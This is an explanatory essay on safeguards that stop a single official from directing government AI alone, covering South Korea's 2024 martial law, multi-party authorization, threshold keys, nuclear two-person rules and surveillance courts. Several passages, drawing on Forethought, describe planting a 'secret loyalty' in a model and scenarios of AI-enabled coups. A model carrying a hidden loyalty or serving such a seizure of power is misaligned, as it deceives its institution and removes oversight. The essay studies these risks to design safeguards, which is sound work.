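# Safeguards that keep any single official from directing government AI alone

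## How officials direct government AI, and why their control may need dividing

A government AI system is an AI model together with the instructions, tools and data access that let a public body use it for official work. This work can range from sorting benefit claims to choosing military targets. The directing official is the person who determines what the system does by commanding it, configuring it or choosing the model. Rules divide control of the system when they require the directing official to get another person's consent for certain actions, or to leave a record that another institution can read.

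The case for dividing control of government AI starts from the claim that presidents and ministers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse, delay or talk to a journalist. AI that simply obeys could do the same work without them. This check weakens well before AI replaces everyone, because fewer people remain who could object to an order. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture on AI and presidential power, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) cites Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analysing video, where 20 people using AI now do work that once took 2,000.

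### The South Korean martial law order

At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, where his opponents had a majority. The Assembly has the constitutional power to demand an end to martial law, so much depended on whether enough members could reach the chamber and vote before troops stopped them.

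Several officers slowed the troops down, and Yoomin Won (2025) names them and gives times in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*. The special forces' helicopters needed Colonel Kim Moon-sang's approval to cross Seoul's airspace. He refused three times, including at 22:46, because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. His refusals delayed the helicopters by about forty minutes, and they arrived at 23:40. The Assembly voted at 01:02, two hours and thirty-five minutes after the declaration, so the delay took up roughly a quarter of that time.

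Colonel Cho Sung-hyun was ordered to bring lawmakers out of the building, but he told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. All seven lawyers in the military's counterintelligence command objected to seizing the election commission's servers. Soldiers went to the commission anyway but stalled, some by eating instant noodles at a convenience store (The Korea Times, 2024). The deputy head of the intelligence service took a call from Yoon himself but did not help with the arrests. The national police chief sent officers to the Assembly but did not arrest its members, though Yoon wanted both.

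When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it held that the prompt vote was "only possible due to public resistance and the passive execution of duties" by soldiers and police, in the unofficial translation in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025). Nobody can say how much of the credit belongs to the crowd outside, but a second court has since reached a similar view. It found that one general's troops used no direct force at the Assembly because field officers and soldiers were reluctant and citizens resisted, and that this did not clear the general who had sent them, according to Choi Ki-chul of iNews24 (2026).

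Many people complied, including soldiers who broke windows to get into the Assembly and police who sealed it so thoroughly that some members climbed the walls. In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five former commanders to between nine and eighteen years in prison, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). A month earlier, two field commanders who had led troops at the Assembly received twelve and ten years, according to Yoon Jun-ho of the Segye Ilbo (2026). The former president received a life sentence in February 2026, after a judge found that he had used soldiers and police to try to seize the Assembly, arrest opponents and establish unchecked power, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. An appeals court will rule on that conviction on 26 January 2027, according to Hong and Lee (2026) in the Korean press.

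Two of Yoon's other convictions suggest limits to relying on refusal or on formal rules. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court sentenced him to 23 years for covertly ordering drones into Pyongyang, about two months before martial law, to create a pretext for it, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). The drones flew, and an officer who launches a drone at a hostile neighbour may have no way of knowing that the purpose is domestic. In July the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year term for offences that included denying Cabinet members their right to deliberate on the declaration, falsifying the official proclamation to hide this, and then destroying the document, according to AP's *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*. South Korea already had a rule requiring the president to consult others, but Yoon evaded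 it.

### Why a machine might not refuse

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists several reasons American officials have to refuse an unlawful order. The law protects employees from punishment at work for refusing to break it, prosecutors under a later president may charge those who comply, and officials bring moral and political commitments to the job. By default, none of these reasons applies to AI systems, which cannot be imprisoned. Insiders exposed the Abu Ghraib abuses and the My Lai massacre, but an AI system will not go to the press because its builders will have designed it to keep government secrets.

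A model may still refuse if its developer trained it to. Some legal scholars want governments to require this, and call it law-following AI. But every copy of a model has the same disposition to refuse, so anyone with enough authority over the system can change it in all of them at once. A president cannot do that overnight to thousands of soldiers, who each decide for themselves based on what they can see.

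### Six points of control

A government AI system could merge records from tax, immigration, customs and benefits agencies, search them for possible crimes and recommend whom to prosecute. This system is hypothetical, but parts of it exist. Software from the company Palantir already joins databases across dozens of agencies, Rozenshtein notes, and FBI algorithms rate thousands of tip-line calls a day. Prosecution is a high-stakes action, meaning one that can take away life, liberty, property or political rights, or that is hard to reverse. An official could turn this system on political opponents by choosing the model, training or modifying it, writing its standing instructions, granting it tools and data, giving it a single order, or switching off its record-keeping.

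An official directing government AI first chooses a model. A commercial model comes with its maker's restrictions and might refuse to assemble a file on an opposition senator, but the official can then look for one that will. If anyone can download a model, its maker has no say in how officials use it. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting body, used Meta's Llama 2 to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation, and Meta had no way to withhold the model. AI companies also keep versions with few guardrails for their own staff. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think heads of state may well be able to demand unrestricted access on national security grounds.

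Further training is slower and harder to see. Engineers could train the model on a selection of old cases, marked as worth prosecuting or not. If the cases marked "worth prosecuting" come mostly from one party's donors, the model will tend to score similar people higher. No document will state this preference, because it is stored in millions of numerical weights. Forethought calls a deliberate version of this a secret loyalty, in which the system appears to serve the institution while working for someone else. In April 2025, Forethought judged that planting one in a prominent system unnoticed would be very difficult because it took so much technical work, but expected that to change once AI could do the work.

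Standing instructions are the text a model receives before every task. Rewriting them takes minutes and requires no engineers. An instruction such as "Give priority to non-profit groups with foreign donors" reads like ordinary enforcement policy, but whether it is depends on which groups have foreign donors.

An official can also direct a system without instructing it, by choosing which data it can access. If the official connects one party's donor records but not the other's, the system can find offences only in that party's records. The system's tools determine whether a person reviews its findings before they have any effect. A prosecutor would have to read a draft memo and decide whether to act on it, but a system that can issue subpoenas or freeze bank accounts can act before anyone reads its findings.

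An official could also simply order an AI to find something chargeable on forty particular people. American law contains thousands of criminal statutes and millions of regulations, so a thorough enough search is likely to turn something up. These people used to be protected because investigators would have had to spend months on each of them. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that cheap data processing could allow officials to prosecute political enemies on an unprecedented scale.

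Last, the official can interfere with the AI activity record, the stored account of who instructed the system, what they told it and what it did. The official may not need to delete anything to do this. According to the same article, government contracts with AI companies often require the company to retain no data, so there may be no record unless the agency keeps its own copy.

Hypothetical numbers show why the record matters so much in this example. Suppose the merged data reveal 100,000 people who have broken some minor rule, including 500 the government would like to hurt, and prosecutors have time for 1,000 cases. Choosing cases at random would include about five of those 500 people, while a ranking that puts them first would include them all. Every one of them is guilty, and each file, read alone, would satisfy an honest prosecutor or judge. No single file would reveal the abuse, because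 none contains the ranking or the 99,000 people who were passed over.

Even-handed use would cause a different problem. Rozenshtein argues that Congress set harsh penalties expecting prosecutors to let small violations go, so a system that catches every violation would lead to far more severe punishment than Congress intended. The president could defend such enforcement as faithful execution of the law.

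### Two arguments about AI that serves one leader

Forethought's report extends the worry from one system to a whole state. Forethought argues that even dictators need soldiers and clerks, which spreads power around, but that sufficiently advanced AI could replace those people with systems loyal to a single person. It does not expect such loyalty by default. It expects pressure to make government AI follow the law, but gives three reasons why that pressure may fail. First, leaders benefit from obedient systems and have the standing to push for them. Second, correct behaviour is hard to specify, since a model may lack the context to judge an order, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities themselves disagree about what is legal. Third, war or disaster leaves less time for scrutiny.

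In one scenario, a military buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no guidance on which comes first. Nobody intends a coup, but this gap in the specification is enough to make one possible later. The army would not need to be fully automated, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the military did not intervene.

This argument relies on scenarios, and it assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as military planning, well beyond what existed when the paper was written. It also assumes that institutions will hand over a great deal of force to machines before settling whom the machines obey. I emphasize this second assumption because the paper's remedies, such as a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup, aim to prevent this.

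The unitary executive theory holds that all executive authority belongs to the president, who must therefore control everyone who exercises it. No president can do this in practice, because the executive branch has nearly three million employees, presidents have attention for perhaps twenty or thirty issues, and career staff can misread guidance or delay acting on it. Rozenshtein proposes training a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts. Agencies would run every memo and recommendation through the model, which would generate a presidential view even on subjects the president may never have considered, such as wetlands permits or organic labelling. Staff would periodically check a sample of its answers with the president to keep it accurate.

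The email-sorting episode is evidence that an administration will use AI to read its employees' answers in bulk. The rest is projection, though Rozenshtein thinks current tools are good enough or soon will be. His scheme also falls short as a description of presidential control, because whoever selects the training material and writes the instructions, possibly an unelected aide, effectively decides the thousands of questions the president never sees.

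### The case for letting elected leaders direct it

Voters choose a president partly to change what agencies do, and staff who quietly stall a lawful change are overruling the voters. O'Keefe and colleagues grant that helping a president carry out a policy agenda has significant benefits, and that reasonable people disagree about how much bureaucratic friction is worth having. Rozenshtein rejects the strong form of the democratic argument, which says that if the president is the only official the entire nation elects, a system that brings every decision into line with the president's preferences seems perfectly accountable. He argues that professional independence and expert dissent inside government protect against tyranny, and that perfect control would remove them.

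The Korean case does not settle this. Colonel Kim asked what a flight was for and refused approval three times because he got no clear answer. A civil servant who dislikes a lawful deregulation can use the same method, and the two refusals look alike from the outside. They differ in whether the order was lawful, but in both cases a subordinate judges that alone, often in a hurry and without having to explain it to anyone. Won, who admires the officers, concedes that it is usually "not even desirable" for people lower in the chain of command to question orders.

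The loss of informal resistance is a better reason to add a few formal checks where error or abuse would do most harm than to recreate that resistance everywhere. At each check, a named person would give or withhold consent and have to answer for the decision. An elected government could then change policy on organic labelling as fast as its software allows, but it would need someone else's agreement for a mass prosecution or a domestic military operation.

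### Before, during and after an action

Separation of powers is the older form of this idea. It assigns making laws, carrying them out and applying them in disputes to different bodies so that each can check the others. In the United States, these bodies are Congress, the president and the courts. Safeguards on government AI can draw on all three branches, and they can act at different times.

Before a government AI system acts, a second official or a judge can withhold consent, Congress can prohibit the use, and a purchasing rule can keep an unsuitable model out of the agency. While the system is acting, an operator or an automatic monitor can stop it. Afterwards, an inspector general (the official who audits and investigates an agency from inside), a congressional committee or a court can read the record of the AI's activity and expose abuse, punish it, or reverse whatever can still be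 reversed.

The speed at which an AI system acts limits which safeguards can work. O'Keefe and colleagues note that AI may finish an unlawful action before any court can order a halt, which leaves injured people to seek remedies afterwards, and those are harder to win against the federal government. In a cyberattack that Rozenshtein imagines, an American military system picks a counterattack within about a second of detecting an intrusion and has disrupted the enemy's networks within three minutes. An officer learns of the counterattack only when it is over, so the only human decision that could have affected it was the earlier one to authorize the system. Prosecutions take months, so people can intervene at every stage, but reviewers who looked at the cases one at a time would miss the biased ranking in the earlier example. To catch it, they would need to see the system's instructions and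 the cases it did not recommend.

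## Requiring several officials to approve a high-stakes action

A reviewer who spots a biased ranking still needs a way to stop it. One way is multi-party authorization, which allows an action to run only if at least k of n designated approvers consent. Under a 3-of-5 rule, for example, any three of the five approvers are enough. South Korean soldiers held up the order by stalling, which software does not do by itself. Multi-party authorization deliberately recreates this effect, because the action cannot run if the approvers do nothing.

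Forethought suggests that orders to military AI either pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or need approval from several senior ones, possibly with a judge able to veto the orders. A later list of Forethought's policy ideas includes multi-party authorization for autonomous weapons. Only a Pentagon directive now governs these weapons, and the Pentagon could withdraw it at any time.

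### From the request to its expiry

Suppose the directing official wants the prosecution system in the earlier example to open cases on 1,000 of the 100,000 violations it has found. The official first writes a request that identifies the legal authority for the cases, the rule for ranking people, the model and its standing instructions, and the data the system searched. The request must also include a sample of the people the system passed over, because the chosen files alone would not reveal a biased ranking.

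Software then computes a cryptographic hash of the whole request, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even a comma. Every approver signs this hash. If an official collects three signatures on a list of 1,000 names and then adds another name, the signatures no longer match the request.

The approvers review the request separately, and each should see the evidence before learning how the others voted. If they all follow whoever speaks first, the request gets only one independent judgement. An approver who agrees signs the request with a private key, a long secret number that only that person holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed and exactly what they signed. As long as the signature method is sound, nobody can forge a signature without the private key.

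A separate program, the gate, checks that at least three signatures are valid, come from different people on the current list of approvers, and match the same fingerprint. It withholds the credential that the AI system needs to file charges until these checks pass. The gate has to run outside the AI system. If the only safeguard is an instruction telling the model to wait for approval, anyone who can edit the instructions can remove it.

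Finally, each approval should work only once, for the listed action, and expire after a fixed period. Without an end date, an official could collect approvals in a quiet year and save them for an election.

### Keys that nobody holds alone

The gate that checks for approvals is a weak point, because whoever administers it could set it to accept fewer signatures, or none. A stronger safeguard uses cryptography to ensure that nobody has a working credential until enough people cooperate.

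The cryptographer Adi Shamir described a way to divide a secret like this in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). It relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola, just as two points determine a straight line. To require three people out of five, whoever divides the secret picks a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, chooses its other coefficients at random, and gives each person one point on it. If the secret is 7, the curve might be f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x². The five shares are then f(1) = 12, f(2) = 21, f(3) = 34, f(4) = 51 and f(5) = 72.

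The first three people recover the secret by computing 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7, and any other three can do the same with different multipliers. Two people learn nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret there is a parabola that passes through both their points and crosses the vertical axis at that value. To make this exactly true, real systems replace ordinary arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime. For a threshold of k people, the curve is a polynomial of degree k − 1.

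Secret sharing exposes the key when it is used, because three people must combine their shares to rebuild it, and whoever runs the computer could keep a copy. Threshold signatures avoid this by never assembling the key. Each approver uses a share to compute a partial signature on the request, and software combines any three partial signatures into one ordinary signature. A bank that requires the agency's signature on every account freeze would reject a freeze that only two people had approved, even if the agency's own software allowed it.

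Many such schemes weaken accountability because the finished signature does not reveal which three people took part. An agency that wants named officials to answer for their decisions would have to record the participants separately.

### The arithmetic of k of n

Suppose each approver independently passes an abusive order with probability p. The order succeeds if at least k of the n approvers pass it, which has probability

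P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. Take a 3-of-5 rule and p = 0.2. The chances that exactly three, four or five people consent are 5.12%, 0.64% and 0.03%, which add up to about 5.8%. A single approver would have let the order through 20% of the time.

The same formula works for lawful orders. If each approver approves a lawful order with probability 0.9, the order gets at least three of five votes about 99.1% of the time, compared with 90% for a single approver. On these invented but reasonable numbers, the 3-of-5 rule blocks more abuse than a single approver would and obstructs less lawful work. Requiring all five votes cuts abuse to 0.03%, but lawful orders then succeed only 59% of the time because any one person can block them.

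These probabilities hold only if the approvers decide independently, and an official planning an abuse will try to prevent that. Suppose there is a 30% chance that one official controls every approver, because that official chose them or can dismiss them. The probability that an abusive order succeeds under the 3-of-5 rule then rises from 5.8% to about 34% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.058).

| Rule | Lawful order succeeds | Abusive order succeeds, independent approvers | Abusive order succeeds, 30% chance of common control |
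|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 90% | 20% | 44% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 5.8% | 34% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.7% | 30.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.03% | 30.0% |

Raising the threshold gives very little protection against common control. Requiring five signatures instead of three lowers the risk of abuse only from 34% to 30%, and the government loses about four in ten of its lawful orders. Keeping the 3-of-5 rule but reducing the chance of common control from 30% to 10% lowers the risk to about 15%, with no loss of lawful orders. Who appoints and removes the approvers therefore matters more than how many of them must sign.

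Partial control is also dangerous. If the directing official controls one of the five seats, an abusive order needs two of the other four votes and succeeds 18% of the time. With two seats, it succeeds 49% of the time, and with three, the official needs no other votes. This is a reason to draw approvers from offices whose holders are appointed by different people, although a president's power to remove officials may limit the approvers' independence.

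An official can also resubmit a refused request. If an abusive request has an independent 5.8% chance of approval each time, ten attempts give a 45% chance that at least one succeeds. Approvers should therefore see every earlier refusal, and the gate should reject a repeated request unless the official explains what has changed.

### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The United States has long required two people for work on nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. Each must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized step in the task.

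The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) set out how the service applied the two-person rule. Units marked "no-lone zones" around weapons and critical components. They had to report a violation whenever a lone person had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon or component, even if that person touched nothing. Two people with only interim certification could not form a team, and a guard controlling entry could not pair with someone inside. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that the rule is partly physical in missile silos, where the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both.

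The Air Force's requirement that both people understand the task would be hard to meet with AI. An official who cannot understand the system's instructions, or has no time to read them, could sign a request but would not qualify as the second person.

These rules cover how people handle weapons and carry out orders, but the president alone decides whether to use the weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can ask military leaders for advice but does not need their agreement, and neither they nor Congress can overrule the order. The service attributes this authority to the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces it largely to policy tradition, which the National Security Council first put in writing in 1948.

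The two-person rule protects the president's control from a rogue officer, but it does not restrain the president. A government AI system would have the same weakness if it required two operators but one official directed them both. Approvers can restrain that official only if they can block the decision itself.

Cold War planners designed the nuclear launch system for speed. A missile from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine in perhaps half that, so some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. This is a strong reason to let one person order retaliation during an attack, but a weak reason to let one person order a first strike, when there may be time to consult. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2025 to restrict first use. Officials also have time to consult on prosecutions and benefit decisions, but may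 not during a cyberattack that unfolds in seconds.

### Signing the root of the internet

Computers look up website names in a worldwide directory called the domain name system, and digital signatures let them detect forged answers. These signatures depend on a key for the top level of the directory, the root zone. IANA, which manages the root zone, does not let anyone use this key alone.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outside officers to activate the device that holds the root key. The officers must come from separate organizations and have no affiliation with the bodies that run the root zone, and enough of them must stay for as long as the device is active. The backups depend on a second key, which is split into seven shares, five of which are needed to reconstruct it, so that no person or organization ever holds all of it. The device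 never connects to a network and can destroy the root key if it detects tampering, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an account by one of the outside representatives. The public policy prints the PIN for every officer's card, 11223344, so security depends on who has the cards and who is in the room.

The request has fixed wording too. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that, a month or two before each ceremony, the company Verisign prepares a file of the public keys that need signatures for the next calendar quarter. Under the policy, each signature may be valid for at most 21 days and must normally expire no more than 180 days ahead. Outsiders can check the work afterwards. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the script, signing logs and footage from three cameras for a ceremony held on 12 August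 2026.

In February 2020, a faulty safe mechanism delayed a Root Key Signing Key ceremony by three days. IANA announced the postponement in *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) the day after staff found the fault. A locksmith then needed two days to drill the safe open, according to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020).

The pandemic caused a more serious problem that spring. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reported that the organizers planned to have their own staff stand in for four outside representatives, who had sent them the keys to their safe deposit boxes. When IANA had raised such options in March, Myasoedov (2020) replied on a mailing list that using the credentials without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the model. The plan kept the required number of credentials but gave them to people with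 the same employer. In the arithmetic above, most of the risk comes from that kind of common control.

The ceremonies are good evidence that an organization can enforce a k-of-n rule for years. They are weaker evidence about the approvers' judgement, because the officers only have to confirm that a known file goes through a known procedure, not decide whether a thousand prosecutions are fair.

### Two people to confirm an identification

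European law requires approval by more than one person for only one use of AI, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, nobody using such a system may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. This task suits two people because each can compare the images without relying on the other.

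The rule will not apply until 2 December 2027, the start date that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set for this category of system. Systems already in use by then will generally be exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged.

The two-person requirement also has a broad exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border agencies can detain or deport people, so the check may be missing where a false match would do the most harm. Article 14(5) also does not require the two people to work for different offices, so both could report to the official who wants the arrest.

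### Approvers who follow the machine or their superior

Article 14 also requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for this bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid that prompted them and some without. The gauges were always correct. The aid was usually right, but it missed a few events and gave wrong advice on a few others. When it missed an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When its advice contradicted the gauges, students followed the advice about two-thirds of the time.

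A second official may not catch the AI's mistakes. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) found that students working in two-person crews in a simulator were as likely as those working alone to miss events and follow wrong automated advice. Officials reviewing a prosecution would have more time and more at stake than those students. But they would also see many routine requests, and it is easy to stop reading carefully after a long run without problems.

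If all five approvers rely on the same AI-written summary, their votes are not independent. In the extreme case, they all approve or all refuse, so if each has a 20% chance of approving an abusive order (p = 0.2), the order succeeds 20% of the time whether the rule requires one signature or five. Approvers should therefore have the underlying evidence, and perhaps a second analysis from another company's model. An agency could also mix abusive test requests in with the real ones and count how many each official approves, which would replace the guessed value of p with a measured one.

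Deference to a superior can weaken an approval requirement, and it is hard to measure. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about the legality of a nuclear order to lead to consultation and changes in the order more often than to refusal. Consultation can improve a bad order, but it leaves the decision with the person who gave the order. An approver whose promotion depends on the directing official may also defer. A signature scheme that hides who consented would make it harder to retaliate against officials who refused, but it would also protect those who approved an abuse. One compromise would be to seal the names and let a court open them.

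### Orders split into small parts

A rule has to define which actions need approval, and officials can design orders to fall just below the threshold. If any search covering more than 100 people needs approval, an official can search 500 political opponents without it by issuing six orders that cover at most 90 people each. American law similarly requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 and makes it a crime to split up a deposit to avoid the report.

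An official can also split an order by function. For example, the official could use three separate requests to have an AI system join tax records to donor records for research on fraud, assign risk scores, and draft subpoenas for everyone above a certain score. Each request could look reasonable to an approver who had not seen the other two. AI systems make this easier because they routinely divide a task into hundreds of small steps, such as a database query or a draft letter. An approver who reviews single steps sees only part of the task, and one who approves the overall plan may not notice when the steps depart from it.

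Forethought observes that some misuse becomes apparent only over many sessions, and recommends that AI developers log activity and review it for patterns, considering each user's role. The gate could do part of this before an action runs. It could keep running totals for each directing official and each target group, and require approval when a total passes the threshold, even if the latest order is small. The approvers would see the earlier orders along with the new one. This would catch the six searches, but it would work less well if six officials in different agencies each ran one, unless the agencies shared their totals.

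### Control of the model itself

Approvers who review every order honestly can still lose control if the directing official can change the system that carries out the orders. The official could make their review worthless by replacing the model after they have signed, editing its standing instructions, or adding two allies to the list of approvers. Each of these changes should also need k-of-n approval, and the person who administers the approval process should not work for the directing official.

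Forethought proposes that developers take a digital fingerprint of the model's weights immediately after training and keep copies in several safe places. Each request could then include the fingerprint of the model the approvers agreed to, and the gate could block any other model from running. Forethought also suggests requiring permission from several people before anyone can use a version without guardrails. It recommends dividing development among separate teams and having more than one person review all the code, so that no single insider can plant a hidden loyalty in the model.

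Fingerprinting a model detects only changes made afterwards. If an engineer had already trained the model to favour one party's donors, the fingerprint would still match. Finding that bias would require an audit of the model and its training data by people independent of the official who ordered the training.

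## Requiring a judge's approval first

One approver whom the directing official cannot appoint, promote or dismiss may be a stronger safeguard than five who depend on that official. Judges usually come closest to this independence. Britain and the United States already require a judge's approval for some secret surveillance and publish how often judges refuse. The targets do not know about the surveillance and cannot object, so the judge hears only from the government. A judge asked to approve a high-stakes action by a government AI system would often hear only from the government too.

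### The British double lock

Suppose MI5, Britain's domestic security service, wants to read a suspect's messages. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the head of MI5 applies to a minister, normally the Home Secretary. The minister must conclude that the interception is necessary for a purpose listed in the Act, such as national security or preventing serious crime. The minister must also find it proportionate, meaning that the likely benefit justifies the intrusion and that MI5 could not reasonably get the information in a less intrusive way. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must then approve the minister's decision. This requirement for approval by both a minister and a judge is called the double lock.

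The Act requires Commissioners to review the minister's conclusions, rather than decide the case afresh, using the principles of judicial review, the procedure by which British courts examine official decisions. Courts usually ask whether the official understood the law, considered the right matters and reached a conclusion open to a reasonable person. The Act also requires Commissioners to take enough care to protect privacy, and British courts examine proportionality more closely when a decision interferes with human rights. A Commissioner can therefore refuse a warrant because it is too intrusive, although critics of the bill feared that the judicial review standard would lead Commissioners to approve anything short of absurd. A Commissioner is likely to defer to the minister on how dangerous the suspect is.

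A Commissioner who refuses must give written reasons. The minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who leads the others, whose decision is final. An approved warrant lasts six months. To renew it, the minister must apply the same tests and get a Commissioner's approval again, so MI5 has to explain why an operation that has found nothing should continue.

The Act includes an emergency procedure that lets a minister who sees an urgent need issue a warrant alone. The minister must then inform a Commissioner, who has until the end of the third working day after the day of issue to decide whether to approve it. If the Commissioner refuses, the warrant ends, the agency must stop as soon as it can, and the Commissioner can order it to destroy what it collected. Weekends and public holidays don't count towards the deadline, so a warrant issued on the Thursday before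 Easter could run until the following Thursday without a judge's approval.

The latest annual figures come from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, in IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025).

| Request in 2024 | Considered by a Commissioner | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted interception of communications | 3,059 | 1 |
| Targeted hacking of phones and computers | 3,036 | 8 |
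| Intrusive surveillance, such as a microphone in a home | 515 | 0 |
| Bulk personal datasets | 159 | 1 |
| Bulk interception, hacking and communications data | 80 | 0 |
| Keeping legally privileged material | 144 | 3 |

With a few smaller categories added, Commissioners refused 13 of about 7,200 requests, or roughly one in 550.

Ministers used the emergency procedure much more often than Commissioners refused approval. It accounted for 264 interception warrants, about 9% of the total, and 565 hacking warrants, about 19%. Before the double lock, the Interception of Communications Commissioner (2016) counted 80 urgent warrants out of 3,059, or less than 3%. Those were warrants that a senior official signed on the minister's behalf, so the comparison is rough. Still, adding a judge slows the ordinary route, which may push more cases onto the urgent one.

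The double lock also doesn't cover every warrant. In 2024 ministers issued 436 warrants for interference with property under a 1994 law, and another 92 for acts outside Britain, without a judge's approval. The Commissioners' independence has limits too. Removing one before the end of a term generally takes a vote in both Houses of Parliament, but terms last only three years and the Prime Minister makes the appointments. In spring 2025, IPCO (2025) announced two new Commissioners and new terms for three existing ones. A judge who wants another term has some reason to avoid annoying the government, though the published figures don't show that this has affected a decision.

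### The American surveillance court

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court after a Senate investigation found decades of political spying. The Church Committee, chaired by Senator Frank Church, reported in 1976 that FBI headquarters alone held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. The FBI had bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and tried to discredit him, and the National Security Agency had obtained millions of private telegrams from the companies that carried them. The FBI had also given presidents of both parties political information about their critics. The executive branch had authorized this surveillance itself, so in 1978 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) required it to get a judge's approval first.

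The Chief Justice picks the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's members from sitting federal judges, so the president does not choose who hears a case. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, the Attorney General must approve each application. The application must identify or describe the target, set out sworn facts, say how long the surveillance will last and explain how the government will limit what it collects about Americans. No one represents the target before the judge, who must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

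Since 2015 the court has had a panel of outside advisers with security clearances, and it can appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question. A 2024 law strengthened the expectation that the court will consult independent experts unless it has good reason not to, according to JURIST's *Controversy and Change* (2024). An adviser can dispute the government's reading of the law but is unlikely to discover that an FBI agent left something out of a file.

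In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorize surveillance immediately after informing a judge, but must apply for an order within seven days. If the court refuses, the government generally cannot use what it learned, but the Attorney General can make an exception when someone's life or physical safety is at risk.

The Department of Justice (2026) publishes two sets of figures for 2025 that give very different impressions. The government filed 254 final applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches, 250 of which asked for electronic surveillance. The court approved some surveillance in all 250 and modified the proposed orders in eight. But court rules require the government to submit a proposed version at least seven days before the final application. Of the 257 it received, the court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three entirely.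 The government failed to get exactly what it asked for in 39% of these proposed applications.

### What a low refusal rate means

A judge who refuses only one application in 550 may be approving them without scrutiny, or officials may be fixing or holding back the applications they know the judge would reject. The refusal rate would be low in either case, so the number of applications that change under review is a more useful measure.

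The American figures suggest that review is more than a formality. The two counts of modifications, eight and 82, differ because the government revises proposals when the court raises questions and withdraws some after learning that the court would not grant them. However, some of the 82 changes may have been minor, such as an extra reporting requirement, and the totals do not separate these from changes that protected someone.

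British evidence is strongest for communications data, which shows who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. Trained staff at the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, who are not judges, made about 320,500 decisions on requests for this data in 2024. They rejected only 65 but sent back 29,129, or 9%, for more work. They checked whether the intrusion was justified as well as whether the paperwork was correct. The most common reason for sending a request back was that the applicant had not shown it was necessary, followed by concerns about proportionality and then wrong dates and times.

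Warrants, which are more intrusive, show less sign of revision. Judicial Commissioners sought clarification from outside their office 93 times, in a little over 1% of cases, and most of those applications then succeeded. There were 3,058 interception warrants in 2024, almost the same as the 3,059 counted before judges had to approve them. This is only weak evidence that the double lock changed little, because threats, technology and counting methods have all changed since. Ministers might also prepare more careful applications without making fewer of them.

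Even a judge who reads closely and demands changes can assess only the facts stated in the application. To learn whether those facts are true, someone has to compare approved applications with the evidence behind them.

### The Carter Page applications

In October 2016 the surveillance court let the FBI monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign whom the FBI suspected of working with Russia. The court renewed the order three times. The Justice Department's inspector general later examined the four applications by reviewing more than one million documents and conducting over 170 interviews (DOJ OIG, 2019), and no judge could do a similar review when deciding on an application.

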